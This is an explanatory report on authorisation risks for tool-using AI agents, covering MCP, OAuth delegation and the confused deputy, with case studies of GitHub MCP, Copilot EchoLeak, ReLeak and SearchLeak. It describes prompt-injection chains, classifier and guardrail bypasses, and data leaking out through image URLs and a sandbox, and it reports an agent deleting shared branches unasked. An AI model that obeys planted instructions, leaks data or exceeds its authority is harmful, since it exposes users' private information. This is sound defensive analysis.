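# Security risks of AI agents that use tools: authorisation, central identity control and the limit to non-sensitive work

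## How agents call tools and whose authority they use

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and chooses again until it has finished the task. Its tools are the operations it can run this way, such as searching files or sending email. Companies use agents for office work such as sorting support requests, updating customer records and writing code. This work requires access rights, and agents often use those of the employee who uses them.

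Agents also read many emails, web pages and documents written by outsiders. Text planted in this material can redirect an agent, which then acts with rights the outsider never had. For example, an employee of a software company might type "summarise today's support tickets and email the team".

### One request, step by step

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of the protocol's risks, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines its three parts. The host is the AI application the employee types into. A server is a program that offers tools, on the same machine or elsewhere on the network. The host creates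 one client for each server, a component that sends requests to that server and receives the answers. The company in the example has a ticket server and an email server, so its host runs two clients.

The request then goes through these steps (the tool names are invented):

1. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a name for each tool, a plain-language description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema of the inputs it accepts.
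2. The host merges the two lists and makes them available in the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The employee's request goes into the same context.
3. The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool (`list_tickets`) and fills in its inputs (today's date). Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
4. The host intercepts the call and passes it through the right client to the ticket server as a `tools/call` request. The server looks up the tickets and returns them as text.
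5. The host adds that text to the conversation. The model reads it, writes a summary and produces a second call, `send_email`, with recipients, a subject and a body.
6. The email server sends the message and returns a confirmation, which the host also adds to the conversation. The model reports to the employee that the email has gone out.

Since the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, no session connects a request to earlier ones (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client may first query a server about what it supports, but doesn't have to. Requests normally include the client's name, but this is self-reported and, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, meant for debugging and compatibility. A server that needs to know who sent a request must require a credential.

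A person can approve or deny a tool call between steps 3 and 4. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a human prompt for each one. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the host show the inputs before sending them. These are recommendations, so a host that runs every call without asking breaks no requirement. Gaire and colleagues report that human approval is the main defence in current practice and often the only one. Their survey covers an older, session-based version of the protocol, but the host sits between model and server in both versions.

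### Instructions and data in one stream

By step 5 the context contains text from several authors. The application's developer wrote some standing instructions, the employee wrote the request, the makers of the two servers wrote the tool descriptions, and any customer who filed a ticket today wrote some of the remaining text. The host can label these pieces, but the model still processes them as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next.

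In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". A prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker gives the text straight to the model, for instance as a chat message. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in outside content that the model later reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's response.

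Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because the attacker needs no access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening software to follow. In the ticket example, a customer could include text in a ticket that instructs the assistant to copy other customers' tickets into the email and add an outside recipient. If the model complies, it produces a well-formed `send_email` call. Tool poisoning works the same way, except that the instruction is in a hostile tool description, which enters the context at step 2, before the agent has read any tickets.

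Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database executes them. Developers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database engine separately, so the engine cannot run the input as a command. David C argues that language models offer nothing equivalent. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, mark outside text as data or filter suspicious passages, but in his view these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete remedy. His argument is based on how present models work and gives no success rate for attacks. It would need revisiting if someone built a model with a truly separate channel for data.

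### Access tokens and least privilege

Once the host has passed on a misdirected call, the effect of that call depends on what the ticket and email servers will accept. The servers check who is making the request (authentication) and what that party is allowed to do (authorisation).

The crudest way to pass both checks is to give the agent the employee's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind much of today's access between web services, lists the problems with sharing passwords with other software. The software has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs. The owner cannot cut off one program without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that a separate authorisation server issues once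 the owner has approved. In Hardt's example, a printing service receives a token for a user's stored photos without learning her password.

A token's scope limits which actions it permits, its audience limits which service should accept it, and its lifetime limits how long it works. For the ticket agent, a sensible token would permit only reading tickets, work only at the ticket system and expire within an hour. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, follows the principle of least privilege in recommending that a token carry only the privileges its use requires. It also requires the receiving service to check on every request that the token was meant for that service and that action. These limits matter most when a token is stolen, because an ordinary bearer token works for anyone who presents it. The paper therefore also recommends tokens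 that require the sender to prove knowledge of a secret, so that a copied token is useless by itself.

None of these checks catches the injected email, because the agent is who it claims to be, its token is genuine, and sending email is within its scope. Dong and colleagues point out that permission to see information does not include permission to send it anywhere for any purpose, and that ordinary tool permissions control only whether an agent may use a tool, not what it writes into the call.

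One study tested this with invented customer profiles. A model had to write a tool call for a product offer. Its instructions included a policy restricting the use of personal details such as age and income, but it was also given a memo stating that those details were required. Across five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models, the model broke the policy in 40 of the 90 sessions with an explicit restriction. Under the strictest wording, it did so in 8 of 30 sessions, all with Claude models. Each combination of model, memo and policy was run only once, and no data left the researchers' machine, so the figures are a poor guide to how often deployed products leak data. They are decent evidence, though, that a written instruction to the model is not an access control.

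### Whose credential the agent carries

Companies have three main ways to give an agent credentials, and the choice determines what the agent can access and what an investigator can later reconstruct.

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's own access rights. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard for trading one token for another. Within the rights the token covers, a service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. This prevents the agent from opening anything the employee cannot. But she may have access to years of correspondence and a dozen shared folders, none of which the agent needs to summarise today's tickets. The logs also show only her name, whether she or the agent sent an email. A company can reduce the risk by limiting the scope or duration of the impersonation, which the standard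 expressly allows.

A shared service account avoids dependence on any one employee. The company creates an account for the agent, and everyone uses the agent through that account. The nearest match in OAuth is what Hardt calls the client credentials grant, for software that acts on its own behalf or under access arranged in advance. A shared account suits a job that runs at night with nobody signed in. It works badly with many users, because the account needs enough access for the most privileged user, and everyone else then gets the same access. Unless the host separately checks who is asking, a trainee who cannot open the billing queue can read it through the agent, because the ticket server checks only the agent's account. This requires no injection, and the server's log records the agent but not the trainee.

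Delegation gives the agent its own identity and rights that a named person lends it. Jones and colleagues describe a composite token that identifies both the person represented, here the employee, and the agent acting for them. A service that reads both identities can refuse the agent actions it would allow the employee to take in person, such as deleting tickets in bulk, and can record which of them acted.

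The standards for delegating authority to agents are unfinished. Jones and colleagues make composite tokens optional for authorisation servers. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal rather than a standard, argues that existing specifications supply the building blocks but lack a consistent way to represent a delegated agent across the common token formats. Under token exchange, cancelling the original token does not by default cancel the tokens derived from it, so after an employee revokes her consent, the agent may still have a working credential until it expires.

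Delegation is the best of these arrangements for limiting what an agent can do and recording what it did. But it does not help the agent distinguish the employee's wishes from text planted by a customer, and the composite token is just as valid for an email prompted by the planted text as for one the employee wanted.

### The compiler and the billing file

This fault is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' source code for the machine, was stored in a system directory, SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the engineers had given it a licence to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user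 learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it overwrite the billing records.

The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written. According to Hardy, the trouble was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for which file. Such a program is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. An AI agent is in a position very similar to the compiler's.

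| At Tymshare | In the ticket example |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The user who typed the billing file's name | The customer who wrote the planted text |
| The file name, taken as a destination for output | The ticket text, taken as an instruction |
| The licence to write in SYSX | The agent's tokens for tickets and email |
| The billing records | Other customers' tickets |
| An operating system that checked only the compiler's licence | Servers that check only the agent's tokens |

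Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file was already complicated. The last time Hardy wrote it out, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but cannot give it one for the billing file because he does not have one.

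Hardy's remedy works for a compiler because its two kinds of writing happen at different places in the code, and a programmer can attach the proper authority to each. In an agent, one model makes both choices from one stream of text, and its output doesn't reliably show whose words prompted a given call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, unlike classical ones, which engineers can repair, and he relies mainly on fixed limits outside the model. Hardy's remedy can still partly work there. For example, the host can tie `send_email` to the team's address before any ticket arrives, so the model can't choose the recipient.

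David C also reports a stricter rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes that party's text. Applied literally, the rule would prevent an agent that had just read customers' tickets from emailing the summary, because customers have no right to send mail from the company's account. A person or a fixed program would have to send it instead. This makes the agent safer but less useful, because much of what companies want agents to do is read outsiders' text and then act on it with internal privileges.

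### Likelihood and reach

The risk from an agent depends on how likely it is to be misdirected and how much damage it could then do. The likelihood depends on the model, its training, any filters around it and who can get text into its input. The possible damage depends on everything the agent's credentials and network access let it read or change, regardless of its task. David C measures the possible impact of an agent with tools by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

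A low success rate is weak protection when attempts take little effort. Suppose training and filters limit an attack to one success in a hundred tries. If each try were independent, an attacker who filed a hundred tickets would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that blocks one wording will tend to block it again. David C also points out that failed calls leave traces by which an alert defender can catch an attacker early. But the attacker can change the wording after each failure.

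The number of tickets does not change what the agent can access or do. If the ticket agent can read the employee's full mailbox and write to any address, one successful attack in a hundred is enough to send the mailbox to a stranger. If it has a token for today's tickets and an email tool that can write only to the team's address, the same attack can still put a falsehood or a bad link into the summary, and a colleague may act on it, but the agent cannot email the mailbox to anyone outside. If even that remaining risk is too great, David C advises that the job may be a poor use of a language model. Government guidance in 2026 similarly limited agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

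## The GitHub issue that led an agent to publish private information

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, got an AI agent to publish a user's private information on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. This was a demonstration using repositories they had set up themselves, so nobody lost real data. Every program involved worked as designed, and the leak happened because of how much the agent's credentials allowed it to do.

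A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history, and its owner can make it public or private. On a public repository, any GitHub user can normally file an issue (a bug report or a request), and anyone can read pull requests, which propose changes to the files for the owner to accept or reject.

### From a planted issue to a public leak

According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the user owned a public repository containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal projects and sensitive information. The agent was Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, running the model Claude 4 Opus. It reached the user's GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack then took five steps:

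1. The attacker filed an issue on the Pacman repository. It praised the project, regretted that its author was so little known and proposed a remedy. The reader should go through the README file (the introductory page) of all the author's repositories, add a chapter about the author to the Pacman README and list everything else the author was working on.
2. The owner asked Claude to look at the open issues in the Pacman repository.
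3. The agent fetched the issues and came to the planted one.
4. It followed the instructions and read files in the private repositories.
5. It opened a pull request on the Pacman repository that contained what it had found.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. It was public, so the owner did not have to accept it for the information to leak. A company's source code could leak the same way.

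The issue was in plain English, and the attacker used no technical trick to hide the instructions in it. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary under the same title by the developer Simon Willison, reproduces the issue, which includes the line "The author does not care about privacy!" A person who read it would probably have been suspicious, but the owner had asked the agent to do the reading.

By default, Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs do not say whether the user in their demonstration confirmed each call or had chosen "Always Allow", which they say many users already prefer. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers accept that developers can avoid the attack by checking each action carefully.

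One successful run shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Invariant Labs write that the problem affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. They tested only one model in one application, so this claim is an inference from how the system's parts connect. The inference that other agents are exposed is sound, because any agent with the same access could make the same calls, but the test doesn't show how often other models would comply. The company also sells the scanning and policy software it recommends as a remedy.

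### One token for every repository

Invariant Labs call their finding a critical vulnerability in the GitHub server, but also write that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching it. heise online's independent news report, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, confirms that the demonstration did not exploit a bug. The server answered valid requests made with a valid credential. The same calls would have been correct if the owner had wanted a public page about all their projects. This is another case of the confused deputy, in which the person who wrote the issue takes the place of the user who typed the billing file's name.

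The agent could link the public and private repositories because one credential covered both. GitHub's older personal access tokens, which it calls classic, grant access by broad categories called scopes. The `repo` scope covers every repository the user can open, public or private. According to the documentation for version 1.4.0 of the server (GitHub, 2026), `search_code`, which only reads, needs the `repo` scope, and so does `push_files`, which changes files. A classic token that lets an agent read private code therefore also lets it write to public repositories.

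The server's default settings provide the tools the attack needs. GitHub groups the tools into toolsets, and an owner who chooses none gets a default set that includes those for repositories, issues and pull requests.

GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which an owner can limit to particular repositories and read-only access. Such a token could have interrupted the attack at two steps, as the table shows.

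| Limit | What it would have stopped | What it leaves open | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token for the Pacman repository only | Reading the private repositories | Harmful changes to the Pacman repository | A separate token for each project, and no tasks that span projects |
| A read-only token | Opening the pull request | Reading private files and sending them out through some other tool | The agent cannot comment, fix code or propose changes |
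| One repository per session | Opening a private repository after the public one | Harmful changes within the one repository | A new session for each repository |
| Approval of each call | The private reading or the pull request, if the owner noticed | Any call the owner approves without reading it | Frequent interruptions |

The token for one repository is the best of these for the Pacman case because it keeps the private files out of reach whatever the model does, and it does not rely on anyone paying attention when the attack happens. GitHub's documentation recommends separate tokens for different projects, but narrow tokens cause problems in practice. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* describes a bug in GitHub's command-line program, still present in July 2026, that prevents it from displaying pull requests in some private repositories when used with a fine-grained token.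 Faults like this give developers a reason to go back to a broad token.

A read-only token gives stronger protection than the server's read-only mode. In that mode, the server offers the agent only read tools, but the token may still permit writing. If the agent can run commands on the owner's machine and finds the token there, it can use the token to write to GitHub without going through the server. The Classmethod developer recommends combining read-only mode with a fine-grained token for a similar reason.

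Invariant Labs proposed the limit of one repository per session. Its software compares the repository named in each call with the one named in earlier calls, and blocks the call if they differ. In the demonstration, it would have blocked the agent's first attempt to open a private repository. Tools such as `search_repositories` need a separate rule because they take a search query and no repository name. Without one, the agent could still collect the names of private projects, which were part of the leak. MCP no longer has sessions, so the host or a program running alongside it has to track which calls belong together.

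### How people treat approval prompts

Requiring the owner to approve each call looks like the most flexible limit, because the owner can judge each action in context. An attentive owner who had asked about bug reports would have wondered why the agent wanted to open a private repository. But people get many such prompts, nearly all of them harmless, and after enough of them they stop paying close attention to what they approve. John Hughes calls this approval fatigue in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of the prompts.

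Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Neither percentage proves carelessness, since a careful user would also approve almost everything if almost everything were safe. A controlled test described in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the test replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

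Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify replacing the prompts with automatic checks. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no real consequences for them, and developers might be more careful with their own code. But Anthropic also reports, from its usage data, that 62% of users had either worked in a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Invariant Labs' assumption about "Always Allow" therefore seems realistic.

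People appear to pay more attention to decisions that come up less often. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is loose, because a user may reject a plan just because it is a poor way to do the job. Still, it suggests that a single prompt before the agent puts anything into a public repository would help an owner more than a prompt at every step. Anthropic is moving away from prompts. In October 2026 it announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

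### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An owner can also look for dangerous combinations of access before the agent starts. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have supplied
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

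The theft needs all three, so removing any one prevents it. The Pacman agent could read private repositories, read strangers' issues and write public pull requests. Willison had worried that users would combine the three by connecting several MCP servers, but GitHub's server alone provided them all.

Willison lists similar attacks on many products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. He argues that no vendor can do this for users who combine tools themselves, because each new tool may open another route. For instance, a tool that loads images from the web can send out stolen text as part of an image's address. He knows of no fully reliable defence and advises such users to avoid the combination.

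Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turns a similar idea into a design rule. It is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

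If a task needs all three properties, the agent must not run autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them. Property C is broader than Willison's third item because it includes the ability to "change state", so it covers an agent that deletes a file but sends nothing.

The Pacman session had all three properties, and removing any one of them would have satisfied Meta's rule. The owner could have removed A by showing the agent only issues from trusted contributors, B by giving it a token for the public repository alone, or C by giving it a read-only token. Meta also accepts human approval of outgoing messages as a control on C. An agent may change its configuration during a session, provided that no attack can get through all three stages. The Pacman agent could have started with the public issues and then moved on to the private repositories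 if the host had permanently switched off its ability to publish before the move.

### Harm without a leak

Suppose the owner now gives the agent a token that can read and write only in the Pacman repository. A stranger files an issue that asks the agent to fix a fault by adding a line of code that downloads a program from the stranger's website. If the agent makes the change directly, or the owner accepts it without looking closely, everyone who then installs the game also gets the stranger's program. In a simpler attack, the stranger would ask the agent to delete the game's files.

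The lethal trifecta does not cover this attack, because the agent has no private data to steal. Whether the Rule of Two covers it depends on what counts as a sensitive system. The agent processes untrusted text (property A) and can change state (property C). If a public repository is not sensitive, the agent has only those two properties, and Meta writes that an injection in such a configuration has "no meaningful impact". Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe".

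Meta could reply that a repository that other people install software from is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. That's a reasonable reading, but the rule leaves developers to decide what B covers. A developer who thinks B covers only secrets will approve an agent that can ruin a public project. Developers therefore need to consider what the agent could damage as well as what it could reveal.

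A leak can lead to this kind of damage if it exposes credentials. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) reports a flaw that Orca Security found in GitHub's online programming environment. When a user opened the environment from an issue, GitHub's assistant Copilot automatically received the issue's text as a prompt. An attacker could hide instructions in text that the issue page does not display, and have Copilot send out an access token. The attacker could then have used the token to take control of the repository. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has since patched the flaw. Both frameworks would have flagged this agent, but counting only the private text it could reveal would have underestimated the harm.

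Agents also destroy work with no attacker involved. Hughes describes an incident at Anthropic in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's files. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Neither framework would have flagged the task, because it involved no untrusted text. Meta states that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers still need to apply least privilege.

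### What GitHub changed

Less than three months after the demonstration, GitHub (2025) began to scan the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories. If the scan finds a secret such as a password or an access token, the hosted version of the server blocks the call, though most users can override the block. This closes a common route for stolen credentials. GitHub acknowledges that the scan does not stop leaks of other data. It would not recognise a salary or a plan to move abroad, for example.

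In December, GitHub (2025) added two defences against planted text. The server now strips invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, but this would not have helped in the Pacman case, where the instructions were in plain view. The second defence is an optional lockdown mode, which withholds content in public repositories written by anyone without push access, the right to change the repository's files directly. Lockdown mode would probably have kept the planted issue away from the agent.

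Lockdown mode can make an agent less useful for issue triage, the sorting of incoming reports, which GitHub gives as an example of a workflow that the mode protects. On a public project, most of these reports may well come from strangers, and the agent will no longer see them. The filter has also had faults. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes one in servers that several people share. The server could check one user's content using another user's access rights and so pass untrusted text to the model. Aikido reports a separate error in the mode's permission checks, which GitHub corrected in version 1.0.3.

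Since January 2026, the server has also hidden tools that the user's token does not permit, which GitHub (2026) calls automatic tool filtering. With a classic token, this makes little difference to the attack, because the `repo` scope alone permits both the reading and the writing involved.

By June 2026 an owner could restrict the server to chosen toolsets or individual tools, turn on read-only or lockdown mode, and supply a token with narrower permissions, all of which require the owner to act. GitHub has also started work on tracking where data comes from and where it may go. Its *ifc* package (pkg.go.dev, 2026) labels tool results as public or private and as trusted or untrusted, but leaves enforcement to a separate service.

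In July 2026, Sasi Levi's *GitLost* described the same pattern of attack on another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which runs an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository. Researchers at the security company Noma Labs posted an issue on a public repository, written as a request from a vice-president of sales. Their test workflow could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but Levi found that adding the word "Additionally" to the request got the model past them. The agent fetched the README of a private repository and posted it as a public comment on the issue.

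## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data leaks within an employee's own permissions

The owner of the Pacman repository could have protected the private files by giving the agent a narrower token. Restricting access is harder with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, because it is meant to search whatever an employee can open, including her email, files and chats. Researchers have twice shown that an outsider could steal this material by sending the employee an email. They published EchoLeak in June 2025 and ReLeak, a set of three attacks, on 3 December 2026.

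Mostly the same team found both. The team worked at Aim Security, an AI security firm that Cato Networks bought in September 2025, and is now part of Cato AI Labs.

Both are zero-click attacks, meaning that the victim does not have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. The theft starts only when she asks Copilot an ordinary question and it reads the attacker's email while looking for an answer.

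### EchoLeak: an image address that carried data

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, the system searches the employee's data for passages related to her question and adds them to the context. Her mailbox is part of that data, so a stranger's email can end up beside a confidential report. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes the attack, which in outline went like this:

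1. The attacker sent the employee an email on an everyday subject, such as onboarding new staff, with instructions worked into the text.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about that subject, and the search returned the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the instructions and wrote sensitive data into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to display the image. Its request for that address carried the data to the attacker's server.

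The last step works because a web address can include extra text after the file name. The server receives that text with the request, even if it has no image to send back.

The attacker could not know what the employee would ask, but an email was more likely to match the question if the attacker sent many on different subjects. One long email could also work, because Copilot's search processed it in chunks and each chunk could match a different question.

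Microsoft had several defences in place. The first was a classifier, a program that looks for planted instructions in incoming text. Microsoft calls it the XPIA classifier, after "cross-prompt injection attack", its term for indirect prompt injection. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the email's recipient instead of to the model.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, the plain-text format it uses for links and images. The third defence was a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load images from. Copilot's page allowed only certain domains related to Microsoft services, but one of them belonged to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, which fetches images from outside sites to build link previews. The image address in Copilot's answer pointed to Teams,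 which passed the request on to the attacker's server. Teams was therefore a confused deputy too, because the attacker used the browser's trust in it to reach a server that the policy would have blocked.

An attacker could have used this chain to take email, Office files, Teams chats and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file services. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Aim found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with it. The security company Field Effect notes that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for vulnerability severity. Microsoft said nobody had exploited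 it.

It is debatable whether EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability ever discovered, as the researchers claim and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* repeats. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* dates the first disclosure of the attack path to almost a year earlier. Willison (2024), in *16th June 2024*, had already listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and others among the products that could leak data through image addresses. GitHub fixed the problem in its own chat assistant that month by stopping it from showing images from untrusted domains. Microsoft 365 Copilot already had a similar restriction when Aim tested it. The more important finding from EchoLeak is that this restriction failed because a trusted domain would forward the request.

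### ReLeak: three more ways out

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the Cato team's three new attacks on the same assistant. This time the team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. As before, an outsider sent an email containing planted instructions, Copilot read it while handling a normal request, and the XPIA protections failed to stop the instructions. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot did not carry out direct commands but could be made to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Copilot could then retrieve anything the employee had permission to read.

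The three attacks differed in how the data left. The table sets them beside EchoLeak.

| Attack | Where Copilot put the data | What sent it to the attacker | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | An image address in its answer | Teams, when the browser loaded the image | May 2025 |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | An image address in its answer | Bing, Microsoft's search engine, when the browser loaded the image | 15 November 2026 |
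| ReLeak, documents (CVE-2026-124132) | A link inside a file it created | Microsoft's background processing of stored files | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | A program it wrote and ran | The program itself | 17 September 2026 |

The image route nearly repeats EchoLeak, but uses Bing instead of Teams. The document route is more unusual because the data could leave after the conversation had ended. Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, and Microsoft's systems later followed the link inside it. The team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a second-hand account, reports that the delay was one to eight minutes and that the user never opened the file.

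The code route used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the model write and run Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. According to Microsoft's documentation, as reported by Punto Informatico, the sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic. The researchers found ways around the block and sent data directly to an outside server.

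Each route worked without the other two. An attacker could also have combined them, though the team did not demonstrate all three running together.

Only the code interpreter flaw had a public severity rating when Infosecurity Magazine wrote about the attacks. Microsoft had published it with a CVSS score of 8.6 (high). The other two flaws had reserved CVE numbers but no public details. Comparing 8.6 with EchoLeak's 9.3 therefore does not show whether ReLeak as a whole was less serious.

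Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers. This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Microsoft runs the service, while an outside research team normally cannot see other companies' traffic.

### An employee entitled to the data

According to Microsoft, Copilot can reach only the company data its user already has permission to view (People Matters, *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*). Neither attack broke that rule. Suppose a payroll manager asks Copilot how to request parental leave, and its search finds a planted email containing an instruction to look up the directors' salaries. The file service allows Copilot to read the salary file because the payroll manager has permission to read it, just as it would if she had wanted the file herself.

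The permission check determines whether the user may read the file. Preventing the theft would also have required checking who wrote the instruction and where the data would go next. The file service cannot easily check either, because it receives a valid read request before Copilot has written the answer, document or program that will carry the data out. Aim Security called this kind of failure an "LLM Scope Violation", in which a model leaks information outside the context it was meant for.

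Delegation would not have prevented the leak. Even if Copilot had its own identity alongside the manager's, the access check would still pass for any file Copilot is allowed to read on her behalf.

Better permissions can still reduce the loss. Employees often have access to more than their employers realise, through outdated sharing settings, public links and oversized groups. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, argues that these systems were designed for human users, who would give up when a search became tedious. An agent does not give up, so it can easily search a forgotten folder that no employee would have found. Removing this unneeded access would keep attackers from getting those folders. It would not protect the salary file, because the payroll manager needs it.

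A company can also give Copilot narrower access than the person using it. Some organisations label emails as confidential and use data protection policies to keep Copilot from summarising them. This helps because a planted instruction cannot extract what the assistant is unable to read. But it depends on correct labels and working software. Microsoft has acknowledged a fault that let Copilot summarise confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies, and says it has fixed it. An employee whose daily work is mostly confidential would also get little use from an assistant that cannot read it.

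### Why closing one exit leaves others

An exit is any part of the product that contacts an outside address containing text the model wrote. Image loading, link previews, document processing and code execution all did this in Copilot. Each has an ordinary purpose, and different groups of engineers may well maintain them. If Microsoft leaves even one exit unsecured, an attacker who can still misdirect the model can use it to extract data.

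This happened between EchoLeak and ReLeak. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* summarises. The victim had to click a link, which made Copilot search for data the attacker had chosen. An image address then carried the results out through Bing's "Search by Image" feature, which bypassed the page's limits on where images could come from. The Next Web points out that tools that filter suspicious links were unlikely to flag this one because it was on a genuine microsoft.com domain.

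Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is dated 4 June. Less than three months later, the Cato team reported that data could again leave Copilot through Bing. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* recounts another researcher's talk, which covered a further way for data to leave a Copilot product, through its preview of web pages.

The advisory classifies SearchLeak as command injection, a failure to neutralise special elements in a command. A planted email fits that category poorly, because a request in plain English contains no special elements to remove. A vendor that cannot reliably clean the input has to close the routes by which data can leave, one by one.

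A list of permitted domains does not end this cycle by itself, because it checks only the first address the browser contacts. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image route all defeated or avoided such a list in the same way. The browser contacted a Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker. To make the list effective, Microsoft would have to ensure that no listed service forwards a request to an address the model has written.

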